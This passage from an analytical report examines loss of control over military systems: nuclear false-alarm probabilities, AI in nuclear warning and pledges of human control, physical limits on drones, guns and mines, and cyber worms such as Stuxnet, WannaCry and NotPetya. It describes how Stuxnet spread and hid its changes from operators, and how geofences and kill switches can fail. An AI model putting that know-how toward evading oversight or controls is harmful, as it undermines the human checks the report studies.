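Even a reliable warning system can give mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. Suppose also that in quiet times the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million such hours, the system would give about 100 false alarms and detect about one attack. An alarm would therefore mean about a 1% chance of attack.

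Now suppose that a crisis raises the hourly chance of attack to 1 in 10,000. Over 10 million hours at that level of danger there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and still only 100 false alarms. An alarm would now mean a 91% chance of attack (990 out of 1,090). The general formula is

P(attack given an alarm) = d × a / [d × a + f × (1 − a)]

where d is the detection rate, a is the chance of attack in that hour, and f is the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack. The table varies the assumptions, all of them invented except the false-alarm rate in the second row. That rate comes from the four threat assessment conferences held in 18 months, none of which concerned a real attack.

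| Warning system | Chance of attack after an alarm, quiet times | Chance of attack after an alarm, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per 100,000 hours | 1% | 91% |
| One per 3,300 hours, as in 1979–80 | 0.03% | 25% |
| One per million hours | 9% | 99% |
| One per 100,000 hours, but a second sensor that detects 99% of attacks finds nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The same broken chip is therefore more dangerous in a crisis, even though it displays the same numbers. An officer who believes the alarm is reasoning correctly but will still be wrong about once in eleven alarms. Forces on high alert also need fewer steps to fire, and their commanders may fear that they will lose their missiles if they wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that low tension in November 1979 helped officers doubt the warning. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could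 have led to a more dangerous response if they had occurred during a political confrontation or a Soviet missile test.

However, the dangerous combination of a false alarm and a crisis is rare. A two-week crisis lasts 336 hours, so at one false alarm per 100,000 hours, the chance of one during the crisis is about 0.3%. At the 1979–80 rate, the chance is about 10%, and false warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But if the system gives false alarms often, officers should find each alarm less convincing.

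The last row of the table shows that if a second sensor finds nothing, the chance of attack in the crisis falls from 91% to 9%. This check works only if the sensors fail independently and there is time to consult both. In 1980 the sensors were independent, but the fault was in the messages reporting what they had detected. Officers could catch it because they also had a direct connection to some of the sensors.

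### AI in the warning chain

Armed forces have automated parts of nuclear command since the 1960s. AI would add software that learns patterns from data, whereas older programs follow explicit rules. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early warning as one possible use, with a model trained to recognise missile launches. He cautions that AI has been used in nuclear systems too recently for anyone to measure its effect on the risk of war.

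Such a model would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large dataset of real ones. If simulated data leaked into the live system again, as it did in the 1979 alarm, a model trained on similar simulations would probably classify it with high confidence as a real attack.

Another use is data fusion, combining reports from many sensors into one picture. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for a network to connect its forces. AI would organise and analyse incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Fusion could help officers compare sensors faster, but if it gave them only a combined assessment, it could hide the disagreements between sensors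 and displays that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

AI could also help planners compare strike options or reroute messages around damaged communication links, but there is little public information about either use. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would support nuclear decisions but must never make them. That position would still allow AI to be used at every step before the decision itself.

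A few designs go further. Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, although Horowitz notes that it is unclear how close it is to deployment. A person could still order its launch, but nobody would be on board to react to a fault during a long patrol.

### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and covered only that decision. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had gone further, promising a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have a similar policy. The word "informing" matters because a missile warning informs a decision without making it. But none of these statements specifies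 how much a person must check, so an officer who merely passes on a computer's assessment might satisfy them.

In the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This policy protects the carrying out of a decision better than it protects the earlier stages, such as warning, that inform the decision.

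The broadest demand comes from the UN General Assembly, whose resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

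The United States, France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution, although its principle is close to their own policies. One possible reason is that it also covers warning and communications systems, which a pledge about the launch decision leaves governments free to automate. The vote is therefore better evidence that these states want to keep that freedom than that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also describes a division between states with nuclear weapons and those without. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, but this one put the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

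Outsiders would also struggle to verify any of these pledges. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring neutrons from its warheads. No comparable measurement can show what software does inside a command centre. Even the older kind of arms control has weakened, since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

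### Human decisions based on machine warnings

Even when a state promises that a human will decide, the decision can still depend on machines. In 1980, SAC's officers had direct data from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack. The duty officer still sent crews to their aircraft, because his instructions were to do so on any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater thought this was prudent, since aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. Afterwards SAC changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would first compare NORAD's data with the direct data.

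The error was also unusually easy to recognise, because numbers that changed at random and differed between command posts did not look like an attack. An AI system might instead send every post a consistent but false assessment with a plausible explanation. The report about the Chinese ship was similarly convincing because it looked like ordinary intelligence. In 1980, officers could ask NORAD to explain its data, but NORAD's explanation would be less useful if its staff did not know how their software had reached its conclusion.

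Automation bias could also weaken human checks. Horowitz warns that armed forces could have fewer officers watch for attacks if they came to trust AI completely, or that a future Petrov might defer to the machine. An opponent could exploit the same trust. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch decision.

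### The case for better sensors and more time

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that AI in nuclear command would make false alarms more likely and leave leaders less time to think. Horowitz raises the possibility that software could instead recognise a launch sooner and give leaders back some of the time lost to faster missiles, so they would have less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. He adds that armed forces want control of their nuclear weapons and test systems strictly before using them. They might even trust good software too little and fail to recognise false alarms that it could have caught.

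He expects the danger to depend partly on how secure a country feels. A government confident that its forces would survive a first strike has little reason to accept unreliable automation, while one that fears losing its weapons might take the risk. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system in the 1980s out of that fear. By most accounts, after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made peace safer, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait for proof of an attack. His argument is sound only if the system never mistakes other events for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, and nobody outside Russia can check how reliably it works.

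More accurate warning would reduce the number of false alarms, but officers would find each remaining alarm harder to doubt. In the table, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten, to one per million hours, raises the chance that an alarm in a crisis is real from 91% to 99%. This would still be an improvement overall unless officers became at least ten times as likely to act on a false alarm.

Optimists about human control can point out that people caught all four alarms. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary in 1980, told President Jimmy Carter that more false alerts might occur but that "human safeguards" would prevent irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war that June, because many more people would have had to act first. This is a fair objection to claims that the world was seconds from destruction.

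But four successes are too few to show on their own that the risk is low. Even if each alarm had an independent 50% chance of leading to disaster, people would catch all four about 6% of the time. We also know of these cases only because they ended well. People usually had help from other measurements, too. Sensors contradicted the screens in 1979 and 1980, and in 1995 the rocket's flight path showed that it was not a threat. Only Petrov rejected a warning before he had independent evidence against it.

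Whether AI helps may therefore depend on how governments use the time it saves. If AI saves three minutes and officers use them to consult an independent radar that finds nothing, the chance that an attack is under way in the crisis example falls from 91% to 9%. If commanders instead shorten the procedure by three minutes, the president is no better informed.

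## What stops a malfunctioning weapon: ammunition, endurance and permitted areas

The strongest objection to the claim that military systems are the worst place to lose control of AI is that most weapons run out. A gun runs out of ammunition, a drone runs out of fuel, and a warhead explodes only once. These limits matter because almost no weapon other than a nuclear missile can kill hundreds of thousands of people in one use.

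In the formula for expected harm, the term min(r × T, M) equals the physical limit M whenever the intervention time T is longer than M / r. That ratio is the weapon's emptying time, the time it takes to use up everything it carries. The armed drone in the earlier example had an emptying time of two minutes.

The table compares emptying time with endurance, which is how long a weapon stays dangerous if it does not fire. The figures are approximate and vary between models.

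| Weapon | What it carries | Emptying time | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun, one barrel | 137 rounds | 15 seconds | No fixed limit while loaded |
| Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition | 1 warhead | A single attack | 15 minutes |
| Harpy loitering munition | 1 warhead | A single attack | 2.5 hours |
| MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone | 4 or more missiles | A few minutes | 14 hours or more |
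| Anti-personnel mine | 1 explosive charge | A single explosion | Decades |

A weapon that runs out of ammunition quickly can do only limited harm, but its speed also makes supervision almost useless once it starts firing. With a loitering munition, a person can prevent harm only before the first attack.

### The Oerlikon accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007 a South African air-defence unit was practising with eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun on the far right jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds along the line of guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

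The published durations do not match the gun's rate of fire. Lekota's statement gives "under a second", and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second. But each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, based on the rate that Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Twin Gun GDF009 TREO* lists for a later model. At that rate, a barrel would take roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds and could fire only one in one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives a third version, eight shells in two seconds.

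At 550 rounds a minute for two seconds, r × T is about 18 rounds, while M is 137, the number of rounds in the barrel's magazine. On the minister's account, the gun therefore stopped with most of its ammunition left. Lekota did not explain why it stopped. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), citing another newspaper, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells and stopped only when its magazine was empty, despite an officer's attempts to stop it. The minister's version is more credible, because the press account appeared the day after the accident and mentioned five guns instead of eight.

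More ammunition might not have killed many more people. The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The burst hit 24 people, and full crews at the other seven guns would have numbered 28. So the number of people within reach can limit the harm more than the ammunition supply does, although the formula assumes that every wrong action does the same harm.

The cause is still in dispute. Early reports suggested a software fault, and Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrading South Africa's air-defence artillery, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials in the 1990s. The trial team had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure instead. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a part connecting the hand-drive selector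 to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns, and said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country.

Engelbrecht reported that the board and the police ruled out both software and negligence as causes. Young disagreed about negligence, saying the available information suggested that the gun had no end-stops, the mechanical blocks that prevent it from turning outside a set arc. Outsiders could not settle the question from the board's full findings, because an opposition party was still demanding their release under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

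Writers on autonomous weapons often cite this accident, but it is weak evidence about AI. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which a clamp holds the barrel on its target, rather than electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrel within set boundaries. The accident is better evidence that it helps to have a limit that does not depend on the rest of the machine. End-stops could have blocked the barrel's swing even after the clamp and gearbox had failed.

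### Runaway aircraft and idle boats

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a target drone, from Point Mugu in California. It stopped responding to radio commands and headed for Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* recounts how two Air Force jets fired all 208 of their rockets at the drone and missed every time. The rockets started brush fires that burned more than 1,000 acres, some of them close to an explosives factory. Fragments went through two homes near Palmdale and hit a car. The drone eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, cutting some power lines.

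The fuel limit therefore worked, and nearly all the damage came from the attempt to intervene sooner. But the Navy was also lucky, because the aircraft had twice turned towards Los Angeles. Fuel limits an aircraft's flight time and range but does not determine where it comes down. Officers could not know where this one would crash, so they had good reason to try to shoot it down.

In the next case, the fuel limit was too high to help. On 2 August 2010 the Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the helicopter should have returned to base automatically but flew north-west because of a "software anomaly". ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) reports that it flew on for about 30 minutes and 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington. The operator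 regained control by switching to another ground station.

Engadget's 2010 headline, *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC*, was exaggerated. A Navy spokesman put the helicopter about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. It was also apparently unarmed. But a Fire Scout can fly for at least five hours, and the operator regained control long before it would have run out of fuel. With a full tank, it would have had fuel for three more hours, enough for about 150 miles at the same speed.

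Larger drones can fly further still. Engadget also mentions a Reaper that the US Air Force had to bring down over Afghanistan in September 2009 after losing control of it. The drone had enough fuel to leave the country, so the Air Force sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down before it could.

Some vehicles stop when they detect a fault. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in a test. Those running Lattice, a control program from the American company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that the problem affected more than a dozen boats. Idling is a sensible default for a boat with faulty instructions, and far better than speeding off with a warhead, but the idle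 boats endangered other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore. Four sailors warned of "potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software at once. The Navy said it had run the exercise safely, and Anduril replied that the failures reported in the press were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests.

Two other tests that summer show why stopping is not always safe. Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled off California in July 2025, and another rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. According to an account reposted on the blog Isegoria, *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, the safety plan was to keep the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. If so, the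 plan relied on distance from other people, which did not protect the towing crews.

### Geofences and the American rule on time and area

A geofence is a boundary stored in software. The vehicle's navigation system estimates its position several times a second, and a program compares the estimate with the boundary. If the vehicle gets too close, the program triggers a preset response, such as turning back or landing. A weapon might also keep its warhead unarmed outside the permitted area.

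The boundary in the software has to lie inside the real one. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and needs ten seconds to turn will travel up to 300 metres past the software boundary. If its position estimate can also be wrong by 200 metres, the designers need a margin of at least 500 metres. No margin is large enough if an opponent transmits false satellite signals that shift the estimate by many kilometres. The drone could then cross a border while its software still showed it inside the permitted area. Comparing camera images with a stored map makes the drone harder to deceive, but this works poorly over water or in fog.

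A geofence can also fail if the software that enforces it is faulty. The Fire Scout had a rule for losing contact, but a software fault kept it from following the rule. Test ranges reduce this risk by fitting missiles with a separate flight-termination system, which has its own receiver and power supply and can destroy the missile even if the guidance computer has failed. An owner can also change a geofence at will, while no software update can increase the fuel a drone carries. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI stopped blocking its civilian drones from restricted areas in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead.

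The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to be designed to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of their commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In that case, a weapon without a radio link, like the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, could comply only by ending the attack. The 2012 version of the directive limited only the time.

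The rule sets no number of minutes or square kilometres, so a commander who intends a long search over a wide area can satisfy it with a weak limit. It also applies only to the United States, and officials can waive the senior review of new autonomous weapons in urgent cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that all states limit the duration, area and scale of use of autonomous weapons. Such limits are most useful against foreseeable errors, such as a weapon that finds no valid target and keeps looking, and less useful against a fault in the system that measures the weapon's position or controls when it stops.

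### Mines and the treaty limits on how long they last

A mine can explode only once, but it can stay live for decades, much longer than most wars last, so governments have had to limit its endurance by treaty. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

The current rules for land mines are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. They are strictest for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each of these mines must have a mechanism that blows it up after a set time and a backup self-deactivation feature, usually a battery that runs down and disables the mine. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more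 than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain, the self-deactivation backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. Deactivated mines still contain explosive, so clearance teams must treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

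These percentages are design standards, and performance in war can be worse. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon claimed that only one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which would have left about 12 duds. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found nearly 2,000 duds in one of Kuwait's seven sectors. Many may no longer have worked as mines, but the claimed failure rate was clearly too low.

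Treaties also depend on governments accepting them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland have recently left. Mines are therefore the clearest exception to the objection that weapons run out of ammunition or power. But mines are dangerous even without AI, and one with better sensors and a reliable timer could harm fewer civilians than an old one.

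### One fault in a thousand drones

The limit on one weapon is a poor guide to how much harm a fleet can do. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with one warhead and a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the faults are independent, one drone will do so on average, and the chance that ten or more will is about one in nine million. If the drones instead share a software fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and affects them all when it does (a common-mode failure), the average is still one wrong attack, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 drones attack the wrong target, even though each can attack only once.

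Shared software is more dangerous here than shared metal parts because copies of a program can all fail on the same misleading input. Metal parts wear out at different times, which is why only one gun swung round at Lohatla, although ten of South Africa's 48 had sheared pins. The drone boats that idled together in May 2025 are a harmless example of many units failing at once.

A mass attack on the wrong target is probably less likely than a mass breakdown, because a drone's engine, navigation, target recognition and fuse must all work for it to hit a target. Most serious faults therefore make it miss or crash. The main exception is a recognition error, which leaves the other parts working. If an update caused every drone to classify ambulances as armoured vehicles, the whole fleet could attack ambulances.

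Launching the drones in waves gives people time to intervene. At 50 drones every ten minutes, a fleet of 1,000 takes 200 minutes to launch. A commander who sees the first wrong strikes and halts the launches after 20 minutes will have sent 100 drones and kept 900. If all 1,000 take off together without radio links, the commander cannot stop any of them. Armies can also use programs from several suppliers, although identical copies are cheaper and easier to maintain.

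Software that proposes targets has no ammunition of its own. Its M is the number of attacks an army can and will make on its advice, and crews reload between attacks. If reviewers approve its errors, the limit is the army's whole stock of bombs and missiles. Physical limits are therefore a strong objection for individual weapons but a much weaker one for decision-support systems, the most common military use of AI. Software that spreads by copying itself can lack even the limit set by an army's stock.

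### A single warhead in the wrong country

A weapon's ammunition supply limits the direct harm, M × h, but does not directly limit the expected harm from escalation, q × E. In the armed-drone example, escalation accounted for 100 of the 120 expected deaths from a failure. If the drone carried one missile instead of four and the chance of escalation stayed the same, the total would fall by only about 13%, to 105.

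That chance depends heavily on where the weapon lands. On 10 March 2022, a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone from the war in Ukraine crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia, after flying more than 500 kilometres through NATO countries. Croatian investigators concluded that it had carried a bomb. Nobody died and no fighting followed, but a crash into a government building could have had very different consequences.

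The number of weapons may still matter, because other governments use it to judge intent. Stanislav Petrov doubted a 1983 Soviet warning of an American missile attack partly because it showed only five missiles. A government could similarly easily believe that a single stray drone was an accident, but it would have much more reason to think the drones were sent deliberately if 1,000 crossed its border at once.

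## Cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It runs on its victims' electricity and processing power, so it has no fuel or ammunition to run out of. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* attributes the cost of a cyber weapon largely to research and development, whereas armies pay for most physical weapons unit by unit.

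In the formula for expected harm, the physical limit M therefore becomes the number of vulnerable computers that the worm can reach. The rate r also grows, because each infected computer attacks others. If infections double every ten minutes, one infected computer becomes 2^(t/10) after t minutes, which is 64 after an hour, 4,096 after two hours and 262,144 after three, as long as vulnerable computers remain. Stopping the worm after two hours instead of three prevents 98% of the infections, whereas in the armed-drone example, stopping the drone after three minutes instead of ten saved nobody.

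Real worms can spread much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Nobody can organise a response in that time, so the designer of a self-copying weapon has to build in any limits on its spread before releasing it.

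A designer can limit how far the code spreads or limit what it does when it arrives. The part that does the damage is called the payload, and a simple way to separate the two is

direct harm = infected computers × share on which the payload acts × harm on each

The separation is not perfect. Slammer had no payload, but its traffic alone overloaded networks and disrupted cash machines and flights.

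It also matters how a state loses control. A weapon can spread further than its operators intended, which is a control failure. Or someone can steal a tool and build a new weapon with it, which is a security failure, since the new weapon may do exactly what the thief wants.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm built to sabotage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. David Sanger of the New York Times, relying on interviews with officials, attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. In a radio interview, Michigan Public's *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012), he said that American officials had tested the worm on a replica of the plant and wrecked a centrifuge with computer commands alone.

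The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the code had to arrive on something like a USB drive and then work without instructions from outside. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analyzed the code for the security company Symantec in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*. They found that it copied itself through USB drives, local networks and the project files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. By 29 September 2010 they had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran, and had seen internet addresses from more than 155 countries. They could count only computers that contacted the worm's control servers, so the true number was probably higher.

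The payload did nothing on almost all of these computers. It required a particular type of Siemens controller, connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of electric motors) from a Finnish manufacturer, an Iranian one, or both. The motors also had to be running at 807 to 1,210 hertz. If everything matched, Stuxnet monitored the machinery for about 13 days and waited another two hours. In the better-understood version of the attack, it then raised the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and, about four weeks later, cut it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. It hid its changes from the plant's operators throughout.

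These conditions formed an interlock, a rule that blocks an action until a safety condition is met, and the interlock seems to have worked. eWEEK reported that 15 Siemens customers had found the worm on their systems by 14 September 2010 and that none had reported damage. According to Sanger, President Barack Obama asked whether the escaped code could harm outside computers and let the operation continue after officials assured him that it could not.

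Stuxnet's makers also limited its spread. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the program would not install itself after 24 June 2012. The expiry date resembles the timers that governments require in scattered land mines, except that it relies on the infected computer's clock.

Accounts conflict on how Stuxnet left Natanz. According to Sanger, the worm escaped by mistake when an engineer's computer picked it up at the plant and spread it around the world after he went online. Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*, quotes an objection from Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens' programming tools. Constantine said the worm could spread only through local networks and removable media, not over the internet, and that it was never widespread.

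Symantec's evidence supports Constantine's account of how Stuxnet spread, but not of how far. Each copy of the worm carried a record of the computers it had passed through, and the researchers traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. From there it had reached 1,800 network domains, which the researchers attributed to contact between partner organisations. The worm could have spread this way without a mistake at Natanz. The dates in Sanger's account are also a problem, because the interview puts the mistake at the end of 2010, months after a Belarusian security company had reported the worm. But the outbreak was hardly contained, since it reached 100,000 computers. Falliere and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach an offline target. If so, they chose to risk the spread, and calling it an escape understates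 their responsibility.

The damage at the target is uncertain too. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10% of these machines (about 870) broke in a normal year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual. But Albright and his co-authors could not confirm that the plant used the frequency converters Stuxnet looked for, and they thought a manufacturing fault was a possible cause.

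Antivirus companies began detecting Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, and Microsoft started to fix the flaws the worm used. The worm's expiry date played little part in ending the outbreak because it was still almost two years away.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers and displaying ransom demands. It spread using EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue a month earlier. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

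The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the WannaCry attack to a North Korean hacking team, but North Korea denies responsibility. If the Americans are right, a state used a stolen American tool, EternalBlue, in its own weapon. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the tool's leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison is, if anything, too mild, because each stolen missile can be fired only once, while everyone who downloaded EternalBlue had a complete copy.

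WannaCry scanned random internet addresses for victims. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that England's National Health Service (NHS) was not the specific target, and that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The BBC's *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the number of countries at more than 150.

An odd feature of its code slowed the WannaCry worm. Each new copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it for about ten dollars, without knowing at first that this would act as a kill switch. Nobody outside the team that wrote the worm knows why the check was there. The programmers may have meant it to detect the artificial environments in which analysts study malicious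 software, since some of these answer every request, rather than to contain the worm.

The kill switch could not restore files that the worm had already locked, and it did not help on networks that blocked access to the address. But it did prevent a second wave. The National Audit Office reports that health officials later identified another 92 organisations, 21 of them NHS trusts, that had contacted the address. Some may have done so while investigating the attack, but others were probably infected without having their files locked.

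According to *NHS cyber attack*, from the UK's data regulator (the ICO), WannaCry disrupted at least 34% of NHS trusts in England, led to an estimated 19,000 or more cancelled appointments, and forced patients in five areas to travel further for emergency care. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared infected hospitals with others and found no increase in deaths, though deaths in hospital are a crude measure of harm from delayed treatment. SC Magazine's *Justice Dept. charges North Korea spy in Sony, WannaCry attacks* quotes an estimate of worldwide damage that is too broad to be very useful, "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars.

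### NotPetya

Six weeks later, on 27 June 2017, attackers delivered a worm now known as NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but in practice it destroyed data. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the identification code it showed to victims was random, so even the attackers could not have used it to unlock a computer. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies involvement.

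NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole network of patched ones. NotPetya stayed on the networks it entered, unlike WannaCry, which searched the internet at random. It also forced each computer to restart after about an hour, which usually stopped that computer from spreading it further.

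These limits might have kept the worm largely inside Ukraine, but many company networks cross the border. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired (2018) that the Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa and that its offices shared an internal network. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had taken a machine in Ghana offline before the worm arrived. In Greenberg's account, that machine held the only surviving copy staff found of the data that governed access to the network.

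Counts of infected computers are unreliable. Microsoft initially counted fewer than 20,000 across 65 countries, mostly in Ukraine. Maersk alone reinstalled more than twice that many, so either Microsoft's data missed most of the infections or Maersk reinstalled many healthy computers as a precaution. Financial losses give a better idea of the scale. American prosecutors said that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, and a White House estimate put the worldwide total at more than $10 billion. There are no confirmed deaths, although the worm disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania.

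NotPetya had no kill switch that could stop the whole outbreak. Researchers found that a file with a certain name would protect a computer, but someone had to create it on each machine. Elsewhere, the worm spread until companies unplugged their computers or it ran out of machines to infect.

It is unclear from the public evidence whether the attackers intended the damage abroad. The worm also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which suggests that the attackers did not control where it went. But they may also have foreseen the spread and not cared, or wanted to punish foreign firms for doing business in Ukraine. NotPetya was a control failure only if the spread was unintended.

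### Viasat

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed Russia. The Ukrainian armed forces used the service, which was probably why the attackers chose it.

The weapon used against Viasat's modems did not copy itself. Viasat reported that the attackers entered its management network through a badly configured remote-access device, then sent commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote memory that the modems needed to connect. By Viasat's count, the attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine, the country under attack, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

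One of those affected was the German manufacturer Enercon, which lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept producing electricity because they could run without a connection, but technicians had to visit any that developed a fault. Viasat sent almost 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks, and by late April Enercon had reconnected about 95% of its turbines.

Viasat had divided its network, which limited the attack. The attackers had entered a separate part that a contractor ran for ordinary broadband customers, so government users and aircraft that Viasat served directly kept their connections. The attackers showed no sign of having added a limit of their own.

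| Case | Devices affected | Countries | Harm and cost | What limited spread or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 100,000 computers | More than 155 | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, possibly because of Stuxnet; no reliable cost estimate | Payload tied to one industrial configuration; three infections per USB drive; expiry date |
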